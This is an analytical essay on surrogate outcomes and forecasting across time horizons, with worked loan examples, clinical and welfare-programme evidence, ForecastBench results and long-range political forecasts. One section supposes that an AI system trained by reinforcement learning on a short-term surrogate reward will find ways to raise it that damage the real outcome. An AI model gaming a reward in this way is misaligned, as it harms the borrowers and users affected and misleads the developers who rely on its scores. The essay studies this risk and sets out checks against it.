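The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same background facts *X*, those who receive the treatment would have done no better or worse without it than the others. Random assignment ensures this. Comparability means that people with the same *S* and *X* have the same distribution of outcomes in the old and new data. Surrogacy is Prentice's requirement, applied to people with the same *X*. It usually means that the treatment affects *Y* only through *S*, and that nothing unmeasured influences both *S* and *Y*.

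An unmeasured influence can bias the index even when the treatment has no side effects. Suppose that borrowers with wealthy parents are more likely both to pay on time in the first year and to repay in full. The bank starts sending payment reminders, which get some borrowers without wealthy parents to pay on time too. Among borrowers with a perfect first year, those who received reminders are then less likely to have wealthy parents, so more of them will default later than the old data suggest, and the index will overestimate the benefit of reminders. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, correct for this by using other variables as indirect measures of the hidden influence. On data from Job Corps, an American job-training programme, their method recovered the experimental results even when hidden influences biased the standard index.

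### A surrogate that gets the direction wrong

Suppose old loans show that each additional percentage point of borrowers who pay on time in the first year leads to 0.3 points more who repay in full. A new version of the bank's model recommends loans with lower payments in the first two years. On-time payment rises by 10 points, so the surrogate predicts an increase in full repayment of

10 × 0.3 = 3 points

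But the payments go up in the third year, which lowers full repayment by 5 points. The true effect is 3 − 5 = −2 points. A larger trial would only estimate the misleading 3 points more precisely.

The bank could avoid the error by including the size of the third-year payment in *S*, as long as some of its old loans had similar increases. Athey and colleagues recommend using several measures for this reason. In their example, a company uses clicks on an advertisement as a surrogate for purchases. If the company learned the relation between clicks and purchases from informative advertisements, it will overestimate the sales from clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time visitors spend on the website would probably reduce the error.

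The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987. Some patients have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that suppressing these would prevent sudden death. The trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only if one of the drugs had already suppressed their extra heartbeats, so the treatment had succeeded on the surrogate before the comparison started. According to Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on the drugs encainide and flecainide died within an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo.

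The investigators stopped giving both drugs in 1989. They then tested a third, ethmozine, but stopped that trial in 1992 because the drug also increased deaths. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and review, says that patients on the drugs had heart events about as often as patients on placebo but were more likely to die from them. Counting extra heartbeats could not reveal this effect. The investigators discovered the mistake with ten months of follow-up. If the deaths had come ten years later, doctors could have prescribed the drugs for a decade before finding out.

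### Predicting nine years of employment from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested their index on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a 1980s California programme that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years (36 quarters), the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

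Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from Riverside to see whether they could have known this earlier. They estimated the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, where the programme emphasised training more and taking any available job less. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters. The next table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming that the effect observed so far will continue.

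| Quarters of data | Effect observed so far | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 24 | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

With six quarters of data, the index was close to the true effect of 6.4 points, while the effect observed over those quarters was almost twice as large because the programme's effect was strong at first and then faded. The index was more accurate because it drew on other counties' records, which showed how much early employment usually contributed to employment over nine years. For earnings, the six-quarter index gave $239 per quarter, close to the true figure of $249.

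Athey and colleagues also used the complete data to test the assumptions. With one quarter of surrogates, surrogacy failed, because people in the programme later had an employment rate 5.2 points higher than people in the control group with the same surrogates and background. With six quarters, the difference was only 0.4 points and could easily be due to chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters. People in Riverside had an employment rate about 1.1 points lower than people in the other counties with the same surrogates and background, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The estimate was still good, probably because the gap affected both Riverside groups about equally and mostly cancelled out when the researchers subtracted one group's average from the other's.

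The first six quarters are themselves a sixth of the 36-quarter outcome, so this success is less impressive than it looks. Testing the assumptions also required the late outcomes, and Athey and colleagues prove that nobody can test them with only the data that the method uses. They also calculated that, with six quarters of data and no surrogacy assumption, the effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so the data could not show whether the programme helped or harmed. If the comparability assumption is dropped instead, the range is −7.6 to +19.4.

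Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. If six quarters of employment data accurately predicted long-term results for many job-training programmes, it would be reasonable to trust them for the next one.

### Nine trials in developing countries

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a broader test on nine randomised trials of cash grants, education, psychotherapy, deworming and other programmes, with outcomes 5 to 20 years after treatment. For each trial, they calculated the true effect, removed the long-term outcomes of the people under study, and estimated the effect again with a surrogate index. They learned the relation between the short-term measures (*S*) and the long-term outcome (*Y*) from the trial's own control group, which makes comparability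 as plausible as possible.

The index still underestimated the effects by about half. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, and the average error was about −0.05 with each of five estimation methods. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the estimates as a lower bound. This is reasonable only if the effects that the surrogates miss go in the same direction as those they capture. If deworming improves both schooling and social skills, an index based on schooling alone underestimates the benefit. In the heart-drug trial, the missing effect went in the opposite direction, so the surrogate made the treatment look much better than it was.

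Bernard and colleagues also concluded that the predictions were biased towards the average, because they varied much less than the true outcomes. This second explanation is weaker, because even correct predictions vary less than individual outcomes, which also depend on luck. If each prediction is the true average outcome for people like that person, a regression of predictions on outcomes should have a slope equal to the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. The slopes and shares are nearly the same in their nine examples, so missing surrogates are the more likely cause.

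The nine trials give the most direct evidence on long horizons, but that evidence is inconclusive. The size of the error grew by 0.009 standard deviations for each additional year between the surrogates and the outcome, with a standard error of 0.005. If that rate is right, ten more years would add 0.09 standard deviations to the error, nearly as much as the average effect. The data are also compatible with no growth. Researchers tend to follow up trials whose early effects were large and seemed likely to last, so the typical error at long horizons may be larger than in this sample.

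The correlation between the index's predictions and individual outcomes ranged from 0.016 to 0.92, but it had no detectable relation to the error in the estimated effect. An index can predict well by relying on things that the treatment does not change. For example, a bank could predict repayment accurately from first-year behaviour that mostly reflects the borrower's income, and learn almost nothing about the effect of a new kind of loan. High predictive accuracy on old data is therefore not a good reason to trust a surrogate.

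The index did give more precise estimates. Their standard errors were on average 52% as large as those of estimates from the real long-term outcomes, because the predictions leave out much of the luck in people's later lives.

### Tests at online companies

Online companies have shorter lags and far more experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses 200 Netflix experiments to test whether an index based on the first 14 days would have led to the same decisions as the average over 63 days. The experiments, on the algorithms that personalise what members see, compared 1,098 variants with the existing system.

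They report that the two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so a rule of never approving any variant would have agreed with them about 79% of the time. The reported percentages also can't all be exact. About 86.5% of the index results were not significant, so the two methods must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases, more than the 5% implied by the reported agreement.

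The results for successful variants are more informative. The index identified 65% of the variants that clearly improved the 63-day outcome, and 79% of the variants it selected were real successes. It never approved a variant that was significantly harmful at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the improvements the index missed, which is feasible when each takes two weeks instead of nine. The test covers a gap of only 49 days, and the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average.

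*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, and that such reversals are overrepresented in published cases because they are more interesting. They thought it was hard to find a better surrogate for a long-term outcome than the same measure taken over a shorter period, such as one week's activity in place of six months'. Participants also pointed out that companies run few long experiments, so their checks of surrogates often lack the statistical power to detect a bad one.

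The exceptions mostly involve content quality, pricing, and games that charge players so much that they leave. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off several quality filters, including those against clickbait and pages built mainly to show advertisements. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

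An effect can also change in size over time while keeping the same direction. In 2025, Sigerson and colleagues analysed an experiment at the music service Pandora and found that the effect of showing more advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. They also tried to predict the effects over 21 months from ordinary user data, without random assignment. Even with detailed controls, their estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. They conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment.

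### What changes when the treatment is a new AI model

These studies show that the second half of premise 5 is false as a general claim about short-term signals. Researchers have checked surrogates against outcomes up to twenty years later, and some surrogates did well. But the treatments in these studies were mostly fixed programmes, drugs or product changes. A developer who replaces a model every few months wants to use the relation between surrogates and outcomes learned from earlier versions to judge a new version that may behave differently.

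Suppose the bank randomly assigns half of its new applicants to the latest version of its model and half to the previous one. Random assignment ensures unconfoundedness, but comparability can still fail if conditions have changed since the bank made the old loans. If interest rates are now rising, for example, borrowers in both groups who pay on time in the first year may be more likely to default later than similar borrowers were in the past.

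Surrogacy fails if the new version improves *S* by other means, as the version that recommends low initial payments does. Two borrowers with the same income and the same perfect first year then have different prospects, depending on which version advised the bank. If all the old loans came from earlier versions, comparability fails as well, because the relation found in those loans does not hold for the half of the trial's borrowers assigned to the new version.

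The error is usually small when the new version has little effect on the surrogates. Suppose a 1-point rise in on-time payment used to come with a 0.3-point rise in full repayment, but now comes with a rise of only 0.1 points. The index then overestimates the new version's benefit by 0.2 points if the version raises on-time payment by 1 point, and by 2 points if it raises it by 10. Athey and colleagues show more generally that failures of comparability matter little when the treatment has little effect on the surrogates. A surrogate is therefore least reliable for the versions that seem to have improved most. The experts at the workshop similarly expected simple short-term measures to do worse for new products and radical changes.

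AI models also differ from a single dose of a treatment because people keep using them. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem for algorithm updates that companies intend to leave in place. A two-week experiment measures the effects of two weeks of use. If students use an AI tutor for a year, it continues to affect them after researchers have measured *S*, and those later effects cannot pass through *S*. Huang and colleagues therefore model the long-term effect as depending on the treatment itself as well as on users' characteristics and short-term results. To do so, they must also assume that the relations between periods stay the same.

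### Training a model on the surrogate

The bank could also use first-year payment as the reward in reinforcement learning, which would reduce the feedback lag from decades to one year. The next table uses invented numbers to show why training on this surrogate is riskier than using it to evaluate a finished model. The last row is the misleading case from earlier.

| Change in the model's advice | Effect on on-time payment | Predicted effect on full repayment | True effect on full repayment |
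|---|---|---|---|
| Check incomes more carefully | +4 points | +1.2 points | +1.2 points |
| Require automatic payments | +6 points | +1.8 points | +0.5 points |
| Lower payments for two years | +10 points | +3.0 points | −2.0 points |

An algorithm that rewards on-time payment favours lower initial payments more than any other change to the loans, although this is the only change that does harm. On-time payment may have been an accurate surrogate for the old loans because few of them had low initial payments. Training makes such loans common, which may make the surrogate invalid.

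The surrogacy assumption fails here because the model finds ways of raising *S* that have a different effect on *Y*. Training also tends to maximize the effect on *S*, which magnifies any failure of comparability. In the Facebook experiment, for example, activity after one month was higher without the filters against clickbait, so an algorithm rewarded at that point would have learned to switch them off.

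There is some evidence that companies can safely optimise a well-made surrogate index. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for deciding how to treat different customers, and later checked them against 18 months of revenue. Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice. Rules learned from the surrogate index did better and, according to Sigerson and colleagues, gave results similar to those of rules learned from the true long-term outcome.

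This result shows that the choice of surrogate matters a great deal, but it does not show what would happen with a language model. The company was choosing among a limited set of customer treatments, so there were few ways to exploit a fault in the index. A language model can write any text, and training can change its behaviour over hundreds of updates. Adding more measures to the index prevents some harmful strategies, but further training would favour any that the new measures still fail to detect.

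A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some measures out of the reward and using them only for evaluation. If the bank trains its model on first-year payments, it could separately check the borrowers' other debts and the payments due in later years. If on-time payments and debt both rose, that would be a warning, even before anyone defaulted. This only works for problems the bank has thought to measure.

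### What new outcomes can repair

Analysts can update an outdated surrogate by re-estimating its relation to the outcome whenever new outcomes arrive. This can restore comparability when conditions change slowly. For example, if rising interest rates have made a good first year of payments a weaker predictor of later repayment, the bank will see this in recent defaults and can give first-year payments less weight.

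The bank can also use new outcomes to detect a failure of surrogacy, by comparing borrowers who had the same first-year record but received loans on the advice of different versions of the model. Athey and colleagues made a similar comparison between people inside and outside the Riverside programme. If one version's borrowers default more often, the index is missing part of that version's effect. The bank can then look for a measure that captures the missing part, such as the size of later payments.

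Experiments are a better source than ordinary records for learning the relation between *S* and *Y*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how to do this by combining many past experiments. In each one, random assignment changes *S* for reasons unrelated to users' wealth or habits. If experiments that raised *S* also tended to raise *Y*, the relation is more likely to be causal. A developer could create such experiments by giving each new version to a random share of users first. But as Sigerson and colleagues point out, the method needs a large and representative collection of long experiments, which few platforms have.

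All these repairs have to wait for the outcomes. For a 63-day outcome like Netflix's, the latest complete data are about two months old, so a developer that releases a version every 60 days is only about one version behind. With a two-year outcome, the same developer would release 12 more versions before the first one's results were complete. For ten-year repayment, a bank that re-estimates the relation in 2026 has to use loans from 2016 or earlier, made before modern language models were available to advise on them. The bank can learn from those loans how borrowers have changed, but not how its current model obtains good first-year results.

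The bank can get a partial answer sooner by using the first year's payments to predict which borrowers will still be up to date after three years, and testing that prediction separately for each model version. If the index fails at three years, the bank has a strong reason to distrust it at ten, though success doesn't rule out later problems. A version that kept payments low for two years would probably fail the three-year test, but one that kept them low for five years would pass.

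## Whether accuracy at short horizons carries over to long ones

A developer who can't wait ten years for an outcome can find out within weeks how good a model's one-month forecasts are. A score on those forecasts is a proxy for the forecaster's skill, whereas a surrogate such as first-year payments substitutes for the outcome of a particular loan. The one-month questions may be unrelated to the long-range ones. A developer who relies on the score therefore assumes horizon generalisation, which means that skill learned on short horizons carries over to long ones.

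The assumption that accuracy carries over from short horizons to long ones can mean three things. The forecasters who rank highest at short horizons may also rank highest at long ones. Their probabilities may stay calibrated, so that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, whether the events are a month or ten years away. Or their long-range forecasts may be accurate enough to be useful, which requires at least beating a simple rule, such as always giving the base rate (the share of similar events that happen).

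### Ranking, calibration and usefulness

One can separate these claims by splitting the Brier score into parts. First, group a person's forecasts by the probability given. Then

Brier score = calibration error + base-rate variance − discrimination

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability given to each group of events and how often those events happened. Base-rate variance, which the forecaster cannot affect, is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of all events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between *p* and how often the events in each group happened. It is high when a forecaster gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't.

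Suppose three people answer the same 100 ten-year questions, and 20 of the events happen. The base-rate variance is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for every question | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| B | 60% for 20 questions (18 happen), 10% for 80 (2 happen) | 0.023 | 0.123 | 0.060 |
| C | 80% for 20 questions (6 happen), 10% for 80 (14 happen) | 0.055 | 0.003 | 0.212 |

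A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish more likely events from less likely ones. B's probabilities are wrong, yet B is by far the most useful of the three. C does worse than the base rate but better than a forecaster who answers 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. If C also beat the 50% forecaster on one-month questions, their ranking would have carried over, although nobody should use C's ten-year forecasts.

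Different decisions require different kinds of accuracy to carry over to long horizons. A developer choosing between two model versions mainly needs their ranking to carry over. A bank that sets interest rates according to each borrower's predicted probability of default also needs those probabilities to stay calibrated.

### What the ForecastBench scores measure

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, whose questions look up to ten years ahead. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In autumn 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. OpenAI had removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July. The paper projected that language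 models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models and searches for recent information before it answers. The institute tested whether each system was less accurate than the superforecasters. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally accurate, was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a test with too little data would also fail to rule it out, so the result does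 not demonstrate that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered their questions once, in mid-2024, and newer systems have answered different ones. Bastani and colleagues therefore adjust each score for the difficulty of the questions. For questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, they judge difficulty by the score of the market's forecast. For questions generated from datasets, they model each score as the sum of a number for the question and a number for the forecaster. GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so its ranking depended on other models that linked the two sets of questions.

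The adjustment gives each forecaster a single number, so it assumes that a system that beats the superforecasters by a certain amount on one-week questions would beat them by the same amount on one-year questions. Its results therefore can't be evidence that skill carries over from short horizons to long ones.

Few of the newest systems' long forecasts have resolved. A system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after submitting its first forecasts, because Bastani and colleagues found that a reliable estimate takes about that long. On the dataset questions, only the 7- and 30-day forecasts are due by then. The institute also has a preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions and usually adds a system after about ten days. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters there, based on forecasts of 30 days or less.

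Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, made a similar objection earlier in the year. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons and towards dataset questions, which favour AI because they have long historical records and clear base rates. In April 2026, superforecasters still led on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI system. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, also from Good Judgment, adds that the longer-range questions, which need more judgement, have not yet resolved.

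The company has a commercial interest in the answer, and part of its case is now out of date. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions too. But a high score on these questions may partly reflect the accuracy of the market's forecasts. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, which received the market's forecast with each question, had mostly copied it, with a correlation of 0.994 between the two sets of forecasts.

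The objection about horizons still stands. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the superforecasters' answers age, that the ranking may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap substantially. Its July announcement gives scores overall and by question type, but not by horizon. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, so that round's one-year outcomes cannot arrive before autumn 2027.

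### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years later

Evidence about accuracy at long horizons is rare even for human forecasters. According to Open Philanthropy, old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score, and the information needed to check them may be unavailable.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the claim with a verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Forecasters counted as experts on a topic if they had worked or written on it professionally. The others were well-educated generalists.

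The next table gives the Brier scores. The base-rate rule assigns every question a probability equal to the share of events that happened by that date, a figure nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Events that happened | Base-rate rule | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
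| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The scores get worse at longer horizons, partly because more of the events had happened by the later dates, which increased the base-rate variance. A fairer measure is the share of the base-rate rule's error that the forecasters removed. On nuclear weapons, the experts removed about two-thirds of it at 10 years and half at 25. On borders, both groups removed about a third at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth at 25.

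*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues' 2024 reply to commentators, reports the AUC, which here measures how well forecasters ranked the events that happened above those that didn't. The nuclear experts' AUC fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25. The generalists' AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.89, so the experts' lead grew. On borders, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

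On nuclear weapons, the group that was better at 5 years was also better at 25, but on borders expertise gave no advantage at any horizon. These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show that the individuals who did best at 5 years also did best at 25.

Calibration held up fairly well. With all horizons combined, the calibration error was only 0.002 or 0.003 for each group on each topic. The nuclear experts' advantage came almost entirely from discrimination, which was 0.046 for them and 0.023 for the generalists. However, forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons most at the longest horizon. Their average forecast was about 2 percentage points too high at 5 years, correct at 10 and 6 points too high at 25.

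### How much of the 25-year success was long-range

The nuclear result depends on very few events. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both rounds of questions but about India only in the 1988 round, so these three changes count as five positive outcomes among 42 questions at the 25-year horizon.

The questions were also cumulative, so a 25-year forecast counted as correct even if the event happened in the first year. The next table shows how long each of the five outcomes took.

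| Country | Forecast made | First counted test | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1997 | 1998 | 1 year |
| North Korea | 1997 | 2006 | 9 years |
| India | 1988 | 1998 | 10 years |
| Pakistan | 1988 | 1998 | 10 years |
| North Korea | 1988 | 2006 | 18 years |

Only one of the five events happened more than about ten years after the forecast. The experts' high 25-year score is therefore mostly evidence that they could identify countries that would test within a decade, and countries that would not test at all. They deserve some credit for identifying the countries that would not test, since they gave Saudi Arabia an average of 6% over 25 years and generalists gave it 14%. But both groups put Iran near 50%, and the scores would have changed if events there had gone differently.

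The statistical tests also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Tetlock and colleagues compared experts with generalists on 126 combinations of country and horizon and found a difference that was very unlikely to be due to chance. But the 5-, 10- and 25-year outcomes for one country overlap, and outcomes in different countries can be linked, as when Pakistan's nuclear tests soon followed India's. Because the results are not independent, the effective sample size is much smaller than 126.

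The task was harder because forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. But Tetlock and colleagues also made the task easier by choosing slow-changing subjects, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

### From a five-year risk to a 25-year risk

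Sometimes a short-range forecast implies a long-range one. If an event has probability *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, its probability of happening at least once in *T* periods is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A probability of 20% over 5 years therefore implies 36% over 10 years and 67% over 25. Forecasters in the 1988 and 1997 studies came closer to this formula than to adding the risks, but most of those who gave 10% or more for the shortest period raised their forecasts too little for the longer ones.

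The formula also shows how a small calibration error can grow. Suppose the true risk is 5% in every five-year period, and a forecaster puts it at 10%. The forecast is 5 points too high over five years, but 18 points too high over 25 years, when the true risk is 23% and the forecast is 41%. A developer who checked only the five-year forecasts would need many outcomes to notice the error, even though it matters a great deal over 25 years.

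The risk may also change from one period to the next. A model could correctly estimate that a borrower has a 1% chance of default in the coming year, but the formula would give the wrong ten-year risk if the loan's interest rate rises in the third year. The ten-year forecast then requires information that the one-year forecasts did not.

### Why nuclear weapons were easier to predict than borders

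Tetlock and colleagues adopt an explanation from political scientist Daniel Treisman, who argues that long-range forecasting is easier when events have regular causes. A country needs certain technology and materials to build a nuclear weapon, and its leaders need a reason to build one despite the drawbacks. Borders change in too many ways for a short list of conditions to cover them. On this view, experts help most when the causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them.

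This explanation fits the results, but Treisman proposed it after seeing them, and two topics are too few to test it. If it is right, a model's accuracy on one-month questions should better predict its long-range accuracy when the same causes affect outcomes at both horizons. A model might predict next month's inflation well by staying close to the current rate, because inflation changes slowly. That method is of little use for inflation in 2036, which depends more on economic policy and on shocks that haven't happened yet.

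Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the errors at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it to 100 years. On this projection, the nuclear experts would still easily beat a forecaster who always answers 50%, while the border forecasters would do no better than that forecaster just after 50 years. Three horizons are a weak basis for this projection, and always answering 50% is an easy standard to beat for rare events.

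### Whether accurate forecasters agree about the distant future

Short-range accuracy might help people decide whose long-range forecasts to trust before anyone can score them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allowed a test of this. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022 to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament had 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved.

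The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that correlations between near-term accuracy and forecasts of various long-term risks were all close to zero and not statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried about 2100 than the least accurate, so a developer would have learned almost nothing from the 38 outcomes about which side to believe.

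This does not show that near-term and long-term accuracy are unrelated, because nobody yet knows which of the forecasts for 2100 are right. It shows only that near-term accuracy did not go with any particular view. The forecasters also differed little in near-term accuracy. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. If most of the variation between individuals was luck as well, their scores would correlate weakly with everything. A rough formula is

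observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If the true correlation were 0.3 and skill accounted for 30% of the variation, the observed correlation would be only about 0.16. With 169 people, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.08, so a result near zero makes a strong relation unlikely but does not rule out a weak one.

In the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war that Tetlock and colleagues studied, experts on nuclear proliferation gave an average probability of 5% for the next 10 years, and generalists gave 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the experts scored better. But for the next 100 years, the experts' average was 40% and the generalists' was 42%. The experts' better record gives no reason to revise the 100-year estimate, because the two groups nearly agree on it.

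On near-term questions, individual participants in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts did about one standard deviation better than individuals and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

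Some of the errors were systematic. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and subject experts gave 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. If people misjudge how fast a technology is improving, their errors will usually grow with the horizon, and their errors on related questions will all be in the same direction.

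The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Researchers can then compare the same people's accuracy over about three years with their accuracy over five to eight. This will directly test whether rankings carry over to longer horizons, although still ones much shorter than 25 years.

### Training on longer horizons

Developers can choose the horizons on which a model trains, which human forecasters can't do for their own experience. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice for dynamical systems such as a swinging double pendulum, in which the present state determines the next. The paper's models predict one step ahead and then use that prediction as the input for the next step. The training horizon is how far ahead the model predicts before the algorithm compares its predictions with what happened.

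Suppose a quantity grows by 5% at each step, but a model has learned a rate of 6%. After one step, its prediction is only about 1% too high, so training on single steps would do little to correct the rate. After 50 steps, the prediction is 61% too high, so training on that horizon would correct the rate much more strongly.

In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially. If two nearly identical states drift apart in proportion to *e*^(*λt*), the number *λ* is called the Lyapunov exponent. Aceituno and colleagues compare a model trained to the best solution at a short horizon *T*ₛ with one trained from there to the best solution at a long horizon *T*ₗ. Each does better at its own horizon, so they calculate the ratio

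*r* = extra error of the short-trained model at *T*ₗ / extra error of the long-trained model at *T*ₛ

They prove that in chaotic systems this ratio scales with *e*^(*λ*(*T*ₗ − *T*ₛ)). If *λ* is 0.5 per day and the horizons are one day and seven days, the exponential is *e*³, or about 20. Ignoring a constant factor, the short-trained model's loss at the long horizon is then about 20 times the long-trained model's loss at the short one. In periodic systems, the ratio grows only in proportion to the difference between the horizons.

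A further theorem shows that training is harder at long horizons, which the argument so far seems to favour. Along a line between two settings of the weights, the error rises and falls, and in a chaotic system the number of these peaks and valleys also grows exponentially with the training horizon. The training algorithm, which lowers the error in small steps, is then more likely to stop in a valley where the error is still high, so the developer may not be able to find a good solution for the long horizon even if one exists.

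Aceituno and colleagues saw both effects when they trained small neural networks on four simulated systems, including the double pendulum and a food web. As the training horizon increased, the error first fell and then rose. The best training horizon was usually neither a single step nor the horizon of the test. They found the same pattern in simulated weather, measured sea-surface temperatures and Amazon's share price, although the share-price results varied a great deal. In the food web, the best horizon became longer when they used more computation, so a developer can't use short training runs to find the best horizon for a long one.

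A possible compromise is to start with a short training horizon and lengthen it gradually. In the simulated systems, this worked better than training on single steps. It beat the best fixed horizon for regular cycles but did worse in more chaotic systems.

### How far the theorems apply to language models

The proofs assume that the system is deterministic, that the model can observe its full state, and that the data cover every kind of state the system visits. They also apply only to models that already approximate the system well. Aceituno and colleagues argue that the results should hold approximately with a little noise, up to a horizon that depends on the amount of noise. They expect the principles to extend to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, but leave that analysis for later work.

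World politics and mortgage lending satisfy few of these assumptions. A language model also normally forecasts an event in 2036 by writing some reasoning and giving a probability, not by simulating each day until then and feeding the result back into itself. It generates this text word by word, but a forecast about 2036 may need no more words than one about next week. The theorems therefore give us reason to suspect that training on short horizons leaves long-range errors uncorrected, but we can't use them to estimate how large those errors are in a language model.

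Aceituno and colleagues could train on any horizon without waiting because they already had recordings of the systems. But to train on a longer horizon, a developer with a current language model has to accept an older knowledge cutoff or wait longer for outcomes.

They also found that short horizons are enough when the model already contains the correct equations and only some numbers in them are unknown. The correct numbers give zero error at every horizon, so training on short horizons finds a solution that also works at long ones, and finds it more easily than training on long horizons does. This agrees with Treisman's argument about regular causes. A model can learn from short-range data to forecast far ahead if the data are enough to identify the causes that operate later and the model can represent them. Longer training horizons become useful again when the data are noisy or the equations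 are slightly wrong.

### A test at one year

For language models, ForecastBench already has much of the data for a direct test. Each dataset question has several forecast dates, so a researcher can compare horizons on the same questions. By early December 2026, the one-year outcomes had come due for every round from July 2024 to late November 2025. A researcher could rank the models in each round by their 30-day scores and again by their one-year scores, then see how closely the rankings agree. Calculating calibration error at each horizon and comparing the forecasts with base rates would test the other two claims.

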